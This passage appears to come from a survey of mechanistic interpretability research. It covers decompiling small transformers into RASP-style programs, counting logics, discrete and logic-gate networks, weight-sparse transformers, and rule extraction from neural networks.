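The evidence from language models is mixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku's last-digit features are close to on-off, but its character-count features are graded. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on GPT-2 small in which small changes to the activations barely affected the output. A layer that restores features to 0 or 1 would have this effect, but they call the result only weak evidence of error correction. They also consider it an open question whether most features in real networks are sparse.

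Packing works for other kinds of computation too. In *Circuits in Superposition* (2024), Bushnaq and Mendel showed that one large network can contain many small networks of any kind, provided that few are active at once. How many fit depends on the total number of weights in the small networks. An overlapping code in a language model could therefore hide a wave or a running count as easily as an AND.

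## Do ordinarily trained networks ever contain a short, readable program?

Some small transformers contain a short, readable program after ordinary training. Researchers have extracted such programs from models that find the most frequent letter in a text, sort numbers, copy lists and match brackets. They rewrote each model's arithmetic in a programming language based on the transformer, then removed the lines that had little effect on the model's answers.

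### A language modelled on the transformer

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced the first language of this kind, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing). A RASP program works on lists that have one entry for each position in a text. Its "select" command compares positions in pairs and marks which ones each position should read, and its "aggregate" command averages a list over the marked positions. Together, these two commands do what an attention head does. Other operations, such as adding two lists or testing whether an entry is greater than 2, act on each position separately, as an MLP layer does.

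A RASP program can find the fraction of a word's letters that are "a" by making a list with a 1 for every "a" and a 0 for every other letter. It then selects all positions and averages the list, which gives 0.5 for "banana". To reverse a word, each position selects the position equally far from the other end and copies its letter. RASP has no loop that runs until some condition is met, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

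RASP is an idealisation. Its select command makes yes-or-no choices, unlike soft attention. Yang and Chiang (2024) note in *Counting Like Transformers* that RASP also lets attention make any comparison between two positions and lets an MLP layer compute any function.

The compiler Tracr turns many RASP programs into transformer weights, so transformers can run such programs, but the early evidence that training produces them was weak. Weiss and colleagues trained one transformer that was 99.9 per cent accurate and reproduced a program's attention patterns, but they had trained it to copy those patterns. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) reports that Weiss and colleagues' other comparisons between programs and trained models showed varying degrees of similarity. For reversing a text, the attention patterns matched only partly.

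### Turning weights into code

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, worked in the opposite direction from Tracr, from trained weights to a program. Their dialect, D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), uses real softmax, so it can represent a model's attention exactly. A D-RASP program starts with one variable for the token at each position and another for the position itself. It has four commands:

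| Command | What it does | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Scores pairs of positions, using a table of numbers | Query-key scores |
| Aggregate | Applies softmax to the scores and averages a variable | Attention |
| Element-wise operation | Applies a function at each position | MLP layer |
| Project | Turns a variable into logits, using a table of numbers | Final weights |

The tables come from multiplying the model's weight matrices together. A table that compares tokens has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary, so a person can look up how strongly one token attends to another. This description leaves out the individual dimensions of the residual stream, which seldom mean anything alone.

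The translation gives a separate variable to every route that information can take through the attention heads. This is exact only if layer normalisation is linear. Layer normalisation ordinarily divides each vector by that vector's standard deviation, so the contribution of one route depends on all the others. Huang and colleagues replace this divisor with a constant and check that the model still gives the same answers. They cite earlier work in which fine-tuning made layer normalisation linear in language models with little loss of performance.

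The exact translation is far too long to read. In a model with four heads per layer, each head creates a new version of every existing variable. The MLP layer, split into a separate function for each variable, then doubles the total. Each layer therefore multiplies the number of variables by ten, from 2 at the start to 20,000 after four layers. The last layer starts with 2,000 variables and needs a line for every pair of them in every head, which accounts for 16 million of the program's 16,201,616 lines.

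To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues put a gate on each connection. Closing a gate replaces what passes through it with a constant. They train the gates to close as often as possible while keeping the output probabilities near the original model's. They start with whole components, then move to finer connections, so they never have to write out the full program. They then try to replace the remaining tables and functions with simple ones from a library, such as "attend to the same token" or "keep only the largest entry".

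They count a decompilation as successful if the program gives the same response as the model on at least 90 per cent of inputs. Responses match only if they agree at every position scored during training, so one wrong token in a copied list of 100 counts as a mismatch. They choose the shortest program that passes.

### Readable programs and longer inputs

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) treats tasks with short RASP programs as easy for a transformer to represent, and on that basis conjectures that transformers trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones if the task has such a program. An instruction such as "average over all earlier positions" works at any length, unlike a method tied to particular positions. If the conjecture is right, readable programs should appear mainly in models that generalise to longer inputs.

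Huang and colleagues tested this on transformers with one, two or four layers. They trained the models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. Some of the tasks were algorithms, such as sorting. Others were formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, and there the model had to identify every symbol that could come next. The table counts a task as generalising if the best model was at least 90 per cent accurate on the longest inputs:

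| | Generalised | Decompiled | Did not generalise | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were copying lists with repeated symbols, adding binary numbers, and parity (judging whether the number of 1s is odd or even). The addition model was right only half the time even on short inputs, so a short program for addition could hardly have matched it. The parity model is more informative, since it was 93.9 per cent accurate on short inputs and 63.2 per cent on the longest. Changing one bit always reverses the correct answer, but in a long input it barely changes the average that attention computes.

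The link also held among models trained on the same task. The method decompiled a two-layer model that copied lists without repetitions and was 99.1 per cent accurate on the longest inputs. It failed on a four-layer model that was perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but got none of the longest ones right.

One objection is that the 90 per cent criterion favours models that generalise. A program has to match the model on inputs of up to 150 tokens, so if the model breaks down after 50, the program must also reproduce its errors, which may follow no simple rule. Huang and colleagues therefore tested six models that were nearly perfect on short inputs but failed on long ones, requiring a match only on the short inputs. The method now worked for three. The other three still depended on ordinary layer normalisation, so a model can give correct answers without containing a program that this method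 can find.

The models that generalised on five formal languages but could not be decompiled also depended on layer normalisation. One of these languages consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. To recognise it, a model must find the most recent symbol that isn't a 2, which is essentially the flip-flop task of finding the latest "write". Earlier theoretical work showed that C-RASP, a relative of RASP based on counting, cannot express this language. The model was still perfect at every length tested, though the test did not include sequences designed to be difficult.

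Another of the five consists of brackets nested up to three deep. The method worked for depths 2, 4 and 12, with similar algorithms each time, so the failure at depth 3 probably comes from how that model used layer normalisation rather than from the task.

Huang and colleagues also trained ten models for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random seed. Readability and generalisation were strongly associated in these experiments, but each sometimes occurred without the other. On three tasks, all ten models generalised and the method decompiled all ten into programs. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, none of the ten generalised, but the method decompiled two. On a task that involves copying lists in which no pair of neighbouring symbols occurs twice, all ten generalised, but the method decompiled only seven.

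### The most frequent letter

The program for finding the most frequent letter has three lines:

1. Average the token variable over all positions, with equal attention to each.
2. Use each letter's average as its logit, multiplied by a constant.
3. Apply softmax.

The attention scores in the first line are all zero, so softmax weights every position equally. Averaging lists that each contain a single 1 produces a histogram. With start and end markers, "banana" has eight tokens. The averages are 0.375 for "a", 0.25 for "n" and 0.125 for "b", so "a" gets the highest logit.

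The choice between letters comes from softmax, which turns a small lead into near certainty if the constant is large. No line of the program compares one letter with another. Huang and colleagues set the constant to 10,000 in the simplified program, so in a text of 150 tokens, a lead of one occurrence becomes a lead of about 67 logits.

This program came from both a one-layer model, whose full translation had 56 lines, and the four-layer model, whose full translation had more than 16 million lines. The ten one-layer models with different random seeds also gave the same program, although pruning had left them with seven different sets of connections. The program therefore describes the procedure regardless of which heads carry it out.

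### Brackets nested up to four deep

The bracket program begins with the same histogram. An MLP layer then applies three tests to it:

- An opening bracket can come next if the share of "(" minus the share of ")" is less than four times the share of the start marker.
- A closing bracket can come next if "(" has a larger share than ")".
- The text can end if the two shares are equal.

The start marker occurs exactly once, so its share is the amount that one token contributes to the average. Four times that share therefore represents four unclosed brackets, whatever the length of the text:

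| Text so far | Share of start marker | Share of "(" | Share of ")" | What can come next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | ( or ) |
| ( ) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | ( or the end |
| ( ( ( ( | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | ) |

In the last row, the difference of 0.8 equals four times 0.2, so the text has reached its maximum depth. Bakalova (2026), in an article with the same title as the joint paper, describes the MLP's step as a threshold calculation. The MLP's inputs are graded, but at a given text length the shares can change only in fixed steps, which are about 0.007 for 150 tokens. If the threshold falls between two possible values, the MLP gives the same result as an exact comparison of whole numbers.

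The library had no function that matched this MLP, so Huang and colleagues inferred the three tests from its outputs on sample inputs. The test inputs were all valid bracket strings, and the program matched the model on 99 per cent of them. It would not detect every invalid string, because a histogram ignores order and so the program treats "( )" and ") (" alike.

Both programs consist of averages and cut-offs, and many of the others are similar. The sorting program attends most to the smallest number above the current one, and an MLP then keeps only the largest entry in the resulting average. The program for copying a list with no repeated tokens follows the procedure of an induction head, which uses attention twice. It first records which token came before each position, then finds the position whose recorded token matches the current one and copies the token there.

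Some programs need no attention. For strings of a's, then b's, then c's, d's and e's, a single table from each letter to its possible successors is enough. Training can also change a model's program. An early checkpoint of one copying model matched pairs of tokens by adding two attention scores. After more training, the model began by combining three tokens in an MLP layer, with about the same accuracy.

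### A logic that can count

The reliance on averages and cut-offs fits what theorists have proved about transformers. Ordinary first-order logic can state that some position or every position in a text has a property. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) explains that this logic is enough to describe hard attention but not soft attention, which can also take into account how many positions have the property.

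Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, therefore added the phrase "at least half of the positions", known as a majority quantifier. With it, three conditions define the texts that consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's:

1. At least half of the letters are a.
2. At least half of the letters are b.
3. No b comes before an a.

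The first two conditions can both be true only if the numbers of a's and b's are equal. Thus "aaabbb" meets all three, "aabbbb" fails the first and "baab" fails the third.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that this logic can express every transformer that gives yes-or-no answers, as long as the number of bits per value grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. If the number of bits is fixed, equal attention fails on long enough texts, because each position's share becomes too small to store and rounds to zero. This limit is mainly theoretical, since bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, allows equal attention over about 10⁴² tokens, although an 8-bit format would allow only about 2,000.

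The proof shows that every such transformer has an equivalent logical sentence, but Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many sentences have no equivalent transformer. As with the decision trees for ReLU networks, the result also holds for random weights, so it is not evidence about training. Translations into logic usually need a formula for each dimension of the residual stream, which makes them long and hard to interpret.

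C-RASP, which Yang and Chiang defined, is closer to the extracted programs. Its variables are either true-or-false values or counts. A program can count how many positions so far meet a condition, add and subtract counts, compare them, and combine the results with AND and NOT. For brackets of any depth, it can check each position as follows:

| Text | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
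| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| More closing than opening? | no | no | yes | no |
| Violations so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal counts AND no violations? | no | yes | no | no |

The full text has two brackets of each kind, but the program rejects it because it stores the violation found at the third position. The program extracted from the trained model doesn't store violations. It didn't need to, because the training data contained only valid strings.

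Yang and Chiang proved that every C-RASP program has an equivalent soft-attention transformer that works for inputs of any length. Attention computes averages, so the transformer stores each count divided by the number of tokens so far. Two counts at the same position have the same divisor, so comparing the divided counts gives the same answer as comparing the original counts. The program for brackets up to four deep relies on the same fact.

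Huang and colleagues proved that a part of D-RASP expresses exactly the same functions as C-RASP. Programs in this part do not use the position variable. They round the result of every average and element-wise operation to a fixed number of bits, and the finite entries in their tables are logarithms of fractions.

The logarithms matter because softmax exponentiates the scores. Suppose a text contains only "(" and ")", with scores of log 2 and 0 respectively. Each "(" then gets twice as much attention as each ")". The opening brackets together get more than half of the attention exactly when twice their number is greater than the number of closing brackets, so a cut-off on a softmax average is equivalent to a comparison between counts.

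Rounding limits each variable to a finite set of values, so AND, OR and NOT can express any function that an MLP layer applies to them. The values must be rounded down so that small negative numbers stay negative. For example, if a text of 1,000 tokens has one more ")" than "(", their average difference is −0.001. Rounding this down to a multiple of 1/16 gives −0.0625, whereas rounding to the nearest multiple would give 0, the same result as for equal counts.

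Under these conditions, soft arithmetic and a discrete logic with counting express the same functions. The extracted programs show that training can find short programs.

### How readable and how general are the programs?

Some of the programs are not very readable. Simple functions from the library replaced only 34 per cent of the select operations, 30 per cent of the project operations and 19 per cent of the MLP operations. People had to interpret the rest from heat maps of the tables or from sample inputs and outputs. One program for three interleaved majority votes has about 20 lines. It matched its model on 92 per cent of inputs after pruning, but on only 80 per cent after the library functions were added. A different model for the same task gave a seven-line program that matched on 97 per cent.

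The 90 per cent criterion compares outputs, and different procedures can give the same outputs. Sun and Toneva (2026) illustrate this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* with the task of deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six RASP programs for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 transformers for each. All 600 were at least 96 per cent accurate. They also cite a proof that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits.

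The evidence for D-RASP programs goes beyond matching outputs, because their lines come from the model's own weights and pruning tests which connections matter. But the method also trains the replacement constants and refits the MLP functions to reproduce the model's behaviour. A stronger test would be to make matching changes to the program and the model and check that the effects match, as Geiger and colleagues require.

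All of these models are small, and each learned a single artificial task. They represent position with a separate vector for each place in the text, an older method that most current language models have abandoned. The method for extracting programs works on standard transformers, unlike methods that make the architecture discrete from the start, but Huang and colleagues have not applied it to a language model. They think a short program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, because the training text covers grammar, facts and many other things at once.

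A language model might still contain short programs for particular tasks. The induction heads in real language models carry out the same two steps as the extracted copying program. Finding other such programs would require separating each one from everything else the model computes with the same weights.

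## Does forcing a network to be discrete make it readable?

Forcing a network to be discrete gives it exact steps that a computer can check, but doesn't by itself make it readable. A discrete program can be thousands of lines long, while a network that uses soft arithmetic can be easy to follow if each task depends on only a few connections.

Researchers have recovered short programs from ordinary small transformers after training. They can instead restrict the network before training so that whatever it learns is already in a simpler form.

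### Transformers that turn into Python

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, designed a transformer that converts exactly into Python code. Its residual stream stores each named variable separately. An attention head reads one variable as its query and one as its key, and a learned table lists which key value matches each query value. The head then copies a variable from the closest matching position, or counts the matches. An MLP layer is a lookup table with two inputs. Training begins with mixtures of the possible choices and lowers the softmax temperature until each mixture becomes a single choice.

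With inputs of at most 16 tokens, the best programs were more than 99 per cent accurate on five of seven algorithmic tasks, but only 75.7 per cent accurate at ranking the items in a list by frequency. Standard transformers did better on most tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the training method rather than the design, because they could write perfect programs by hand for many of the tasks.

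One program for sorting has about 300 lines. Its first attention head checks the input for a 1 when filling early positions of the answer and for a 4 when filling later ones. If it finds the number, that number's score goes up for the position being filled. Each rule is easy to read, but together the rules are more like the "bag of heuristics" in language models than a sorting algorithm.

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, examined a frequency-ranking program with over 2,000 lines and 96 attention and MLP components. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 it should output 4, 3, 1, but it output 4, 4, 1. They traced the scores for the second answer:

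| | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All other contributions | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| Contribution from the number of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

The program had counted the 4s correctly. The mistake came from the last step, which multiplies the variables by learned weights and adds the results. This step is still soft arithmetic, because the design makes everything discrete except the final scores. Lee and colleagues could explain individual errors this way, but they did not recover the program's full method.

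The code was more useful for a simpler task, counting how often each number occurs. One program was right on every example in its test set, but output "six" for an input of seven 4s. Its code showed that it had counted seven, but its list of possible outputs stopped at six because no training example had a higher count. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and trained five new models, which were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven numbers.

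### The Discrete Transformer

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Discrete Transformer, whose residual stream is a list of single numbers. Each part of the network adds a new number to the list without changing the earlier ones, so features can't overlap. An attention head selects one position and copies a number from it. A small MLP module computes a new number from two existing ones. A weighted sum of the whole list gives the answer.

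The network has to learn which numbers to read and which positions to attend to. During training, the temperature of these choices falls from 10 to 0.1. The method also shifts gradually from softmax to sparsemax, which can give exact zeros.

Zhang and colleagues then convert the trained network into a program:

1. They test whether each attention head looks a fixed distance back, or picks the largest or smallest number among the most recent ones.
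2. They record the inputs and outputs of each MLP module, and a search program looks for a short formula that fits them.
3. They drop numbers that have almost no weight in the final sum and write the rest as Python code.

They compared the results with those of MIPS, a 2024 method for recurrent networks such as the LSTM. MIPS approximates the network's internal memory with whole numbers after training and then searches for formulas. On 24 tasks with whole-number answers, MIPS produced a perfect program for 21 and the Discrete Transformer for 20, after rounding. These are some of the results:

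| Task | MIPS | Discrete Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| XOR of the last two bits | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adding binary numbers | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Checking balanced brackets | not perfect | 0.98 |
| Dividing a binary number by 3 | not perfect | 0.67 |
| Simulating motion in a magnetic field | not perfect | 0.02 |

The Discrete Transformer also solved five tasks involving fractional values, such as computing a moving average, with small errors. MIPS can't handle these tasks because it needs whole numbers.

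The comparison leaves out tasks whose rules the formula search could not express, such as recognising palindromes. Some of the remaining tasks are also easier than they sound. For example, judging whether a long list has an odd or even number of 1s is hard for an ordinary transformer, but here the sequence includes the answer for every earlier point, so the network only has to combine the latest answer with the next bit.

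### Arithmetic in the recovered programs

Many of the recovered steps are still arithmetic. The program for the XOR of two bits, x and y, first computes

z = 3.57(x − 0.41)(y − 0.41) − 0.61

and then outputs 0.17x + 0.17y − 0.56z. This simplifies to approximately x + y − 2xy, which equals XOR when both inputs are 0 or 1. The program for AND is stranger. Leaving out a negligible constant, it computes

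z = 0.19(3.28(x − 0.49)/(y − 0.52) − 3.06)

and outputs 0.48x + 0.49y + 0.40z. Both work on all four possible inputs:

| x, y | XOR program | AND program |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| 0, 1 | 0.995 | 0.003 |
| 1, 0 | 0.995 | 0.003 |
| 1, 1 | −0.014 | 1.002 |

The AND formula divides by y − 0.52, so it has no value when y is 0.52 and produces huge numbers nearby. A module built from ReLU units can't behave like this, because its output never jumps or becomes infinite. The formula therefore matches the module's outputs for 0s and 1s but doesn't describe how the module computes them. With only four possible inputs, many formulas would fit equally well.

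The network's design can also determine whether its solution looks like arithmetic or like a choice between inputs. To find the larger of the last two numbers, x and y, the network normally computes y + max(0, x − y). When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLP modules, an attention head learned to pick out the larger number and copy it.

During training, the network solves its task before it becomes fully discrete. Zhang and colleagues measured the error of the soft network and of a hard version that used only the top choice at each point. The soft network's error fell first, and the gap between the two closed slightly later, as the choices settled. Gradual learning therefore finds a soft solution, which the falling temperature then makes discrete.

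Converting a soft network into a discrete program can fail. When Lee and colleagues trained a Transformer Program to add numbers, the soft network got 90.5 per cent of complete answers right at its best point, but the program extracted at that point got only 14.2 per cent. After further training towards discrete choices, the accuracy was 56.1 per cent. On a harder counting task, all five soft networks exceeded 99.89 per cent at their peak, but only one final program was perfect.

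The Discrete Transformer's simplicity also limits what it can compute. Its modules failed to learn the XOR of three bits until they were given three inputs instead of two. Zhang and colleagues had to allow soft attention again for the model to average all the numbers so far. Averaging is a basic step in many of the programs recovered from ordinary transformers, so requiring every head to attend to a single position rules out some short, readable solutions.

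The design also doesn't guarantee a short program. An oversized network that added the last two numbers produced 78 lines of code, partly because several heads did the same job. A penalty on the weights in the final sum reduced this to 22 lines.

### Networks made of logic gates

Logic gate networks have no weighted sums in any layer before the final score. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) introduced a version in which each unit has two inputs, chosen at random before training. Training determines only which of the 16 possible two-input gates each unit becomes.

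Training needs gradual changes, so the network begins with soft versions of the gates, which treat their inputs as probabilities of independent events. AND becomes xy, OR becomes x + y − xy, and XOR becomes x + y − 2xy, the formula Zhang and colleagues recovered. Each unit computes all 16 gates and outputs their average, weighted by a softmax.

Suppose a unit's inputs are 0.9 and 0.2. AND gives 0.18, OR gives 0.92 and XOR gives 0.74. If their shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the unit outputs their weighted average, 0.384. After training, the unit keeps only the gate with the largest share, here AND, and its inputs are always 0 or 1. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this step changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, because one gate already had nearly all the share in most units.

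Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, later arranged the gates into small trees and applied each tree across the whole image. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories:

| Version | Images | Gates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | MNIST | 48,000 | 97.69% |
| 2022 | MNIST | 384,000 | 98.47% |
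| 2022 | CIFAR-10 | 5.12 million | 62.14% |
| 2024 | CIFAR-10 | 61 million | 86.29% |

The main purpose of these networks is speed. They can classify more than a million MNIST images per second on one processor core. An ordinary network needed 22.6 million weights to reach a similar accuracy of 98.40 per cent.

Training is slower. A network with 5 million gates took 90 hours on one graphics processor. Early versions also worked well only up to six layers, because averaging many gates in deeper networks pushed every value towards 0.5. The 2024 version avoids this by starting each gate weighted about 90 per cent towards passing on its first input unchanged. According to *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026), researchers have also built versions for sequences, time series and numerical prediction, but stacking soft gates still weakens the training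 signal.

Even these networks reach their answer by adding up evidence. In a network with 1,000 outputs, 100 are assigned to each of the ten digits, and the network picks the digit with the most 1s. Petersen and colleagues do this because a single gate's output can't show how strongly the evidence supports an answer. The finished network also counts the 1s with logic gates, so discrete logic carries out the addition.

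A person can understand any one gate immediately, but that doesn't explain what 384,000 of them do together. The random wiring makes this harder, because nothing ensures that neighbouring gates work on related information. Researchers had the same problem with the MOS 6502 chip, whose full wiring diagram did not show what its instructions were. In one trained network, few gates were readable "if A then B" rules, and the most common gates in the last layer were XOR and XNOR.

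Small logic networks can be readable. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) trains a network of AND and OR units whose weights determine which inputs each unit uses. An AND unit requires an input to be true if its weight is near 1, requires it to be false if the weight is near −1, and ignores it if the weight is near 0. After training, the network is simplified into IF-THEN rules.

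Trained on finished games of tic-tac-toe, labelled by whether X had won, the network learned the winning rule. The rule is an OR of eight ANDs, one for each line of three squares. It is readable because it is short and because each input, such as "X is in the centre square", already has a meaning, unlike a single pixel of a photograph.

### Keeping the arithmetic but cutting connections

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers keep the usual sums, products and softmax, but most of their weights are exactly zero (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After each training step, the method sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

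Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it, fixing each unit outside the circuit at that unit's average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error.

One circuit closes quotation marks. Python text can begin with a single or a double quote and must end with the same kind. The circuit has 12 nodes, which are individual units or channels, and nine connections. It works in three steps:

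1. In the first MLP layer, one unit detects an opening quote of either kind. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first unit's signal as its key, so the last position attends to the opening quote. It uses the second unit's signal as its value and copies it to the last position.
3. A positive value raises the logit of a double quote, and a negative value raises that of a single quote.

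For example, if the second signal is 2 or −2 at the opening quote and zero everywhere else, and the head gives the opening quote 0.9 of its attention, it copies 1.8 or −1.8. The circuit follows the rule "if the text began with a double quote, end with one", but it does so using the sign of a number and a weighted average.

When Gao and colleagues removed a task's circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on that task collapsed. The quote circuit is also fairly separate from the rest of the model. Its two units and its attention channels have 41 connections in total, and the circuit uses nine of them.

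Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "opening bracket" signal over the text so far. A second head compares the average with a fixed score, and softmax turns the comparison into a nearly yes-or-no answer. This circuit doesn't correct for the length of the text, unlike the bracket program recovered from an ordinary small transformer, which compared its average with the share of the start marker.

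Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Geiger and colleagues ask an explanation to make this kind of prediction about new inputs.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that AI chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save little work. With the total size fixed, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect weight-sparse models to match the most capable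 models.

Researchers have also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other type of quote. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect.

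### Discreteness or fewer connections?

Gao and colleagues tested discreteness by forcing every activation in a circuit to take one of two values. Many circuits still worked. Among models of the same total size, those with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits, but these circuits usually tolerated the restriction less well. Though noisy, the results suggest that making a network sparser doesn't automatically make it more discrete.

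Some of the signals that resisted being made discrete were still understandable. One signal in the bracket circuit has three levels, which show whether the current position is outside a list, inside one list or inside two. Others rise steadily through the text, so recent tokens get more attention.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) found that removing connections also makes individual weights easier to explain. They deleted one weight at a time and asked a language model to write a short Python function identifying where the deletion changed the predictions. The function counted as a good description if restoring the weight only at those places recovered at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25 per cent.

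In a sparse model of simple stories, 9.6 per cent of the nonzero weights had a short description that reliably predicted when the weight mattered on new text, compared with 1.5 per cent in a dense model with the same architecture. One of these weights affected words related to speech, such as "called" and "shouted". The figure for OpenAI's sparse model was 15 per cent. Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models therefore still had no reliable short description of when they matter, and the test did not cover what the weights do.

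The evidence suggests that reducing a network's connections does more to make it readable than making it discrete, although none of these studies compares the two in otherwise identical networks. The number of connections per unit can't be the whole explanation, since every logic gate has only two inputs and logic gate networks are still hard to read. The number of parts a person must follow to explain one behaviour seems to matter more. Training a weight-sparse model also selects which connections survive, while the original logic gate networks are wired at random.

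Discreteness helps more clearly with checking a program. Lee and colleagues translated Transformer Programs into logical constraints and used an automatic solver to search for inputs that made the programs give wrong answers. The solver found errors that the test sets had missed. But checking one counting program took about 100 minutes for inputs of seven tokens, and for eight tokens the solver had not finished after eight hours.

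## How far can soft arithmetic be written as human-style rules?

Short rules can describe some of a network's arithmetic exactly, but often only if they can refer to how many inputs are on. For example, a unit with ten binary inputs, a weight of 1 on each and a bias of −4.5 is active when at least five inputs are on. Without counting, the same rule needs a separate AND clause for every set of five inputs, joined by OR. There are 252 such clauses, and all of them are necessary because only one is true when exactly five inputs are on.

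| Rule | AND clauses needed |
|---|---|
| At least 2 of 4 | 6 |
| At least 5 of 10 | 252 |
| At least 10 of 20 | 184,756 |
| At least 15 of 30 | 155,117,520 |

The rule grows this fast only if it has to be written as a flat list. A circuit that first adds up the inputs in binary can compute the same function for ten inputs with a few dozen gates. But a person reading those gates would have to recognise that they form an adder, and would then explain the unit by saying that it counts.

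### Rules that count

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, looked for rules of the form "if M of these N conditions are true". Such a rule is an AND when M equals N and an OR when M is 1.

One of their tasks was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. The rules they took from the biological literature listed the exact DNA letters to expect at certain places. No letter appears in every promoter, and the rules missed all 53 promoters in the data. Towell and Shavlik built the rules into a network of sigmoid units, with large weights for the listed letters and small weights for everything else. They trained this network on examples and then extracted new rules from it:

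1. Group the connections into each unit by weight, and give every connection its group's average.
2. Delete the groups that make no difference to whether the unit is active.
3. Retrain the biases while keeping the weights fixed.
4. Write each unit as a rule, in M-of-N form where possible.

One unit has four connections with an average weight of 1.1 and three with an average of 6.1. Suppose its cut-off is 11. Two strong connections give 12.2, which is enough to turn the unit on, while one strong connection and all four weak ones give only 10.5. The weak connections never change the result, so the rule is "at least 2 of the 3 strong connections are active".

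Other units need a weighted count. In another example, a unit is active if 5.1 times the number of true conditions among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, is more than 10. That happens if at least two of B to E are true, if one of them and at least two of X to Z are true, or if X, Y and Z are all true. If listing the combinations this way would take more than five rules, the method keeps the weighted count. The method extracted nine rules from the promoter network, which had about 3,000 connections, and five of those rules still contain weights.

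The rules gave the same answers as the networks on 99 per cent of the training examples in the promoter task and 93 per cent in another DNA task. An older method, which lists sufficient combinations of inputs one by one, matched the networks on 86 to 87 per cent and needed more than 300 rules for each task.

On the few training examples that the networks got wrong, the M-of-N rules agreed with the networks far less often, only 10 per cent of the time for promoters and 31 per cent for the other task. The rules are therefore a better guide to the task than to the networks' mistakes. Towell and Shavlik blame such mismatches mainly on the combined effect of many weak connections that the rules leave out. Leaving them out can also help. On artificial problems, the extracted rules usually needed fewer training examples than the network to classify every case correctly, because the weak connections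 had picked up accidental patterns.

The method assumes that every unit is nearly saturated at 0 or 1, and that training doesn't change what a unit stands for. The units of an ordinary network start with random weights and no assigned meaning, so someone has to find out what they respond to before writing rules about them.

### Logical formulas for single units

Mu and Andreas (2020) automated this search in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*. They studied 512 units near the end of a network that recognises scenes in photographs. Their test images had labels for every pixel, drawn from 1,105 concepts such as "water", "table" and "blue". For each unit, they marked the places in the images where its activation was in the top 0.5 per cent. They then looked for a formula that picked out the same places by combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT.

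Each formula's score is the number of pixels where the formula holds and the unit is active, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. The average score was 0.059 for formulas with a single concept and 0.099 for formulas with up to ten. If the two areas are equally large, a score of 0.099 means that about 18 per cent of each area overlaps the other. Formulas with more than ten concepts scored only slightly higher.

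The longer formulas could still correct a misleading label. The best single concept for unit 106 was "bullring", with a score of 0.05. The ten-concept formula also included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields, excluded football fields, and scored 0.17. The unit seems to detect most kinds of sports ground.

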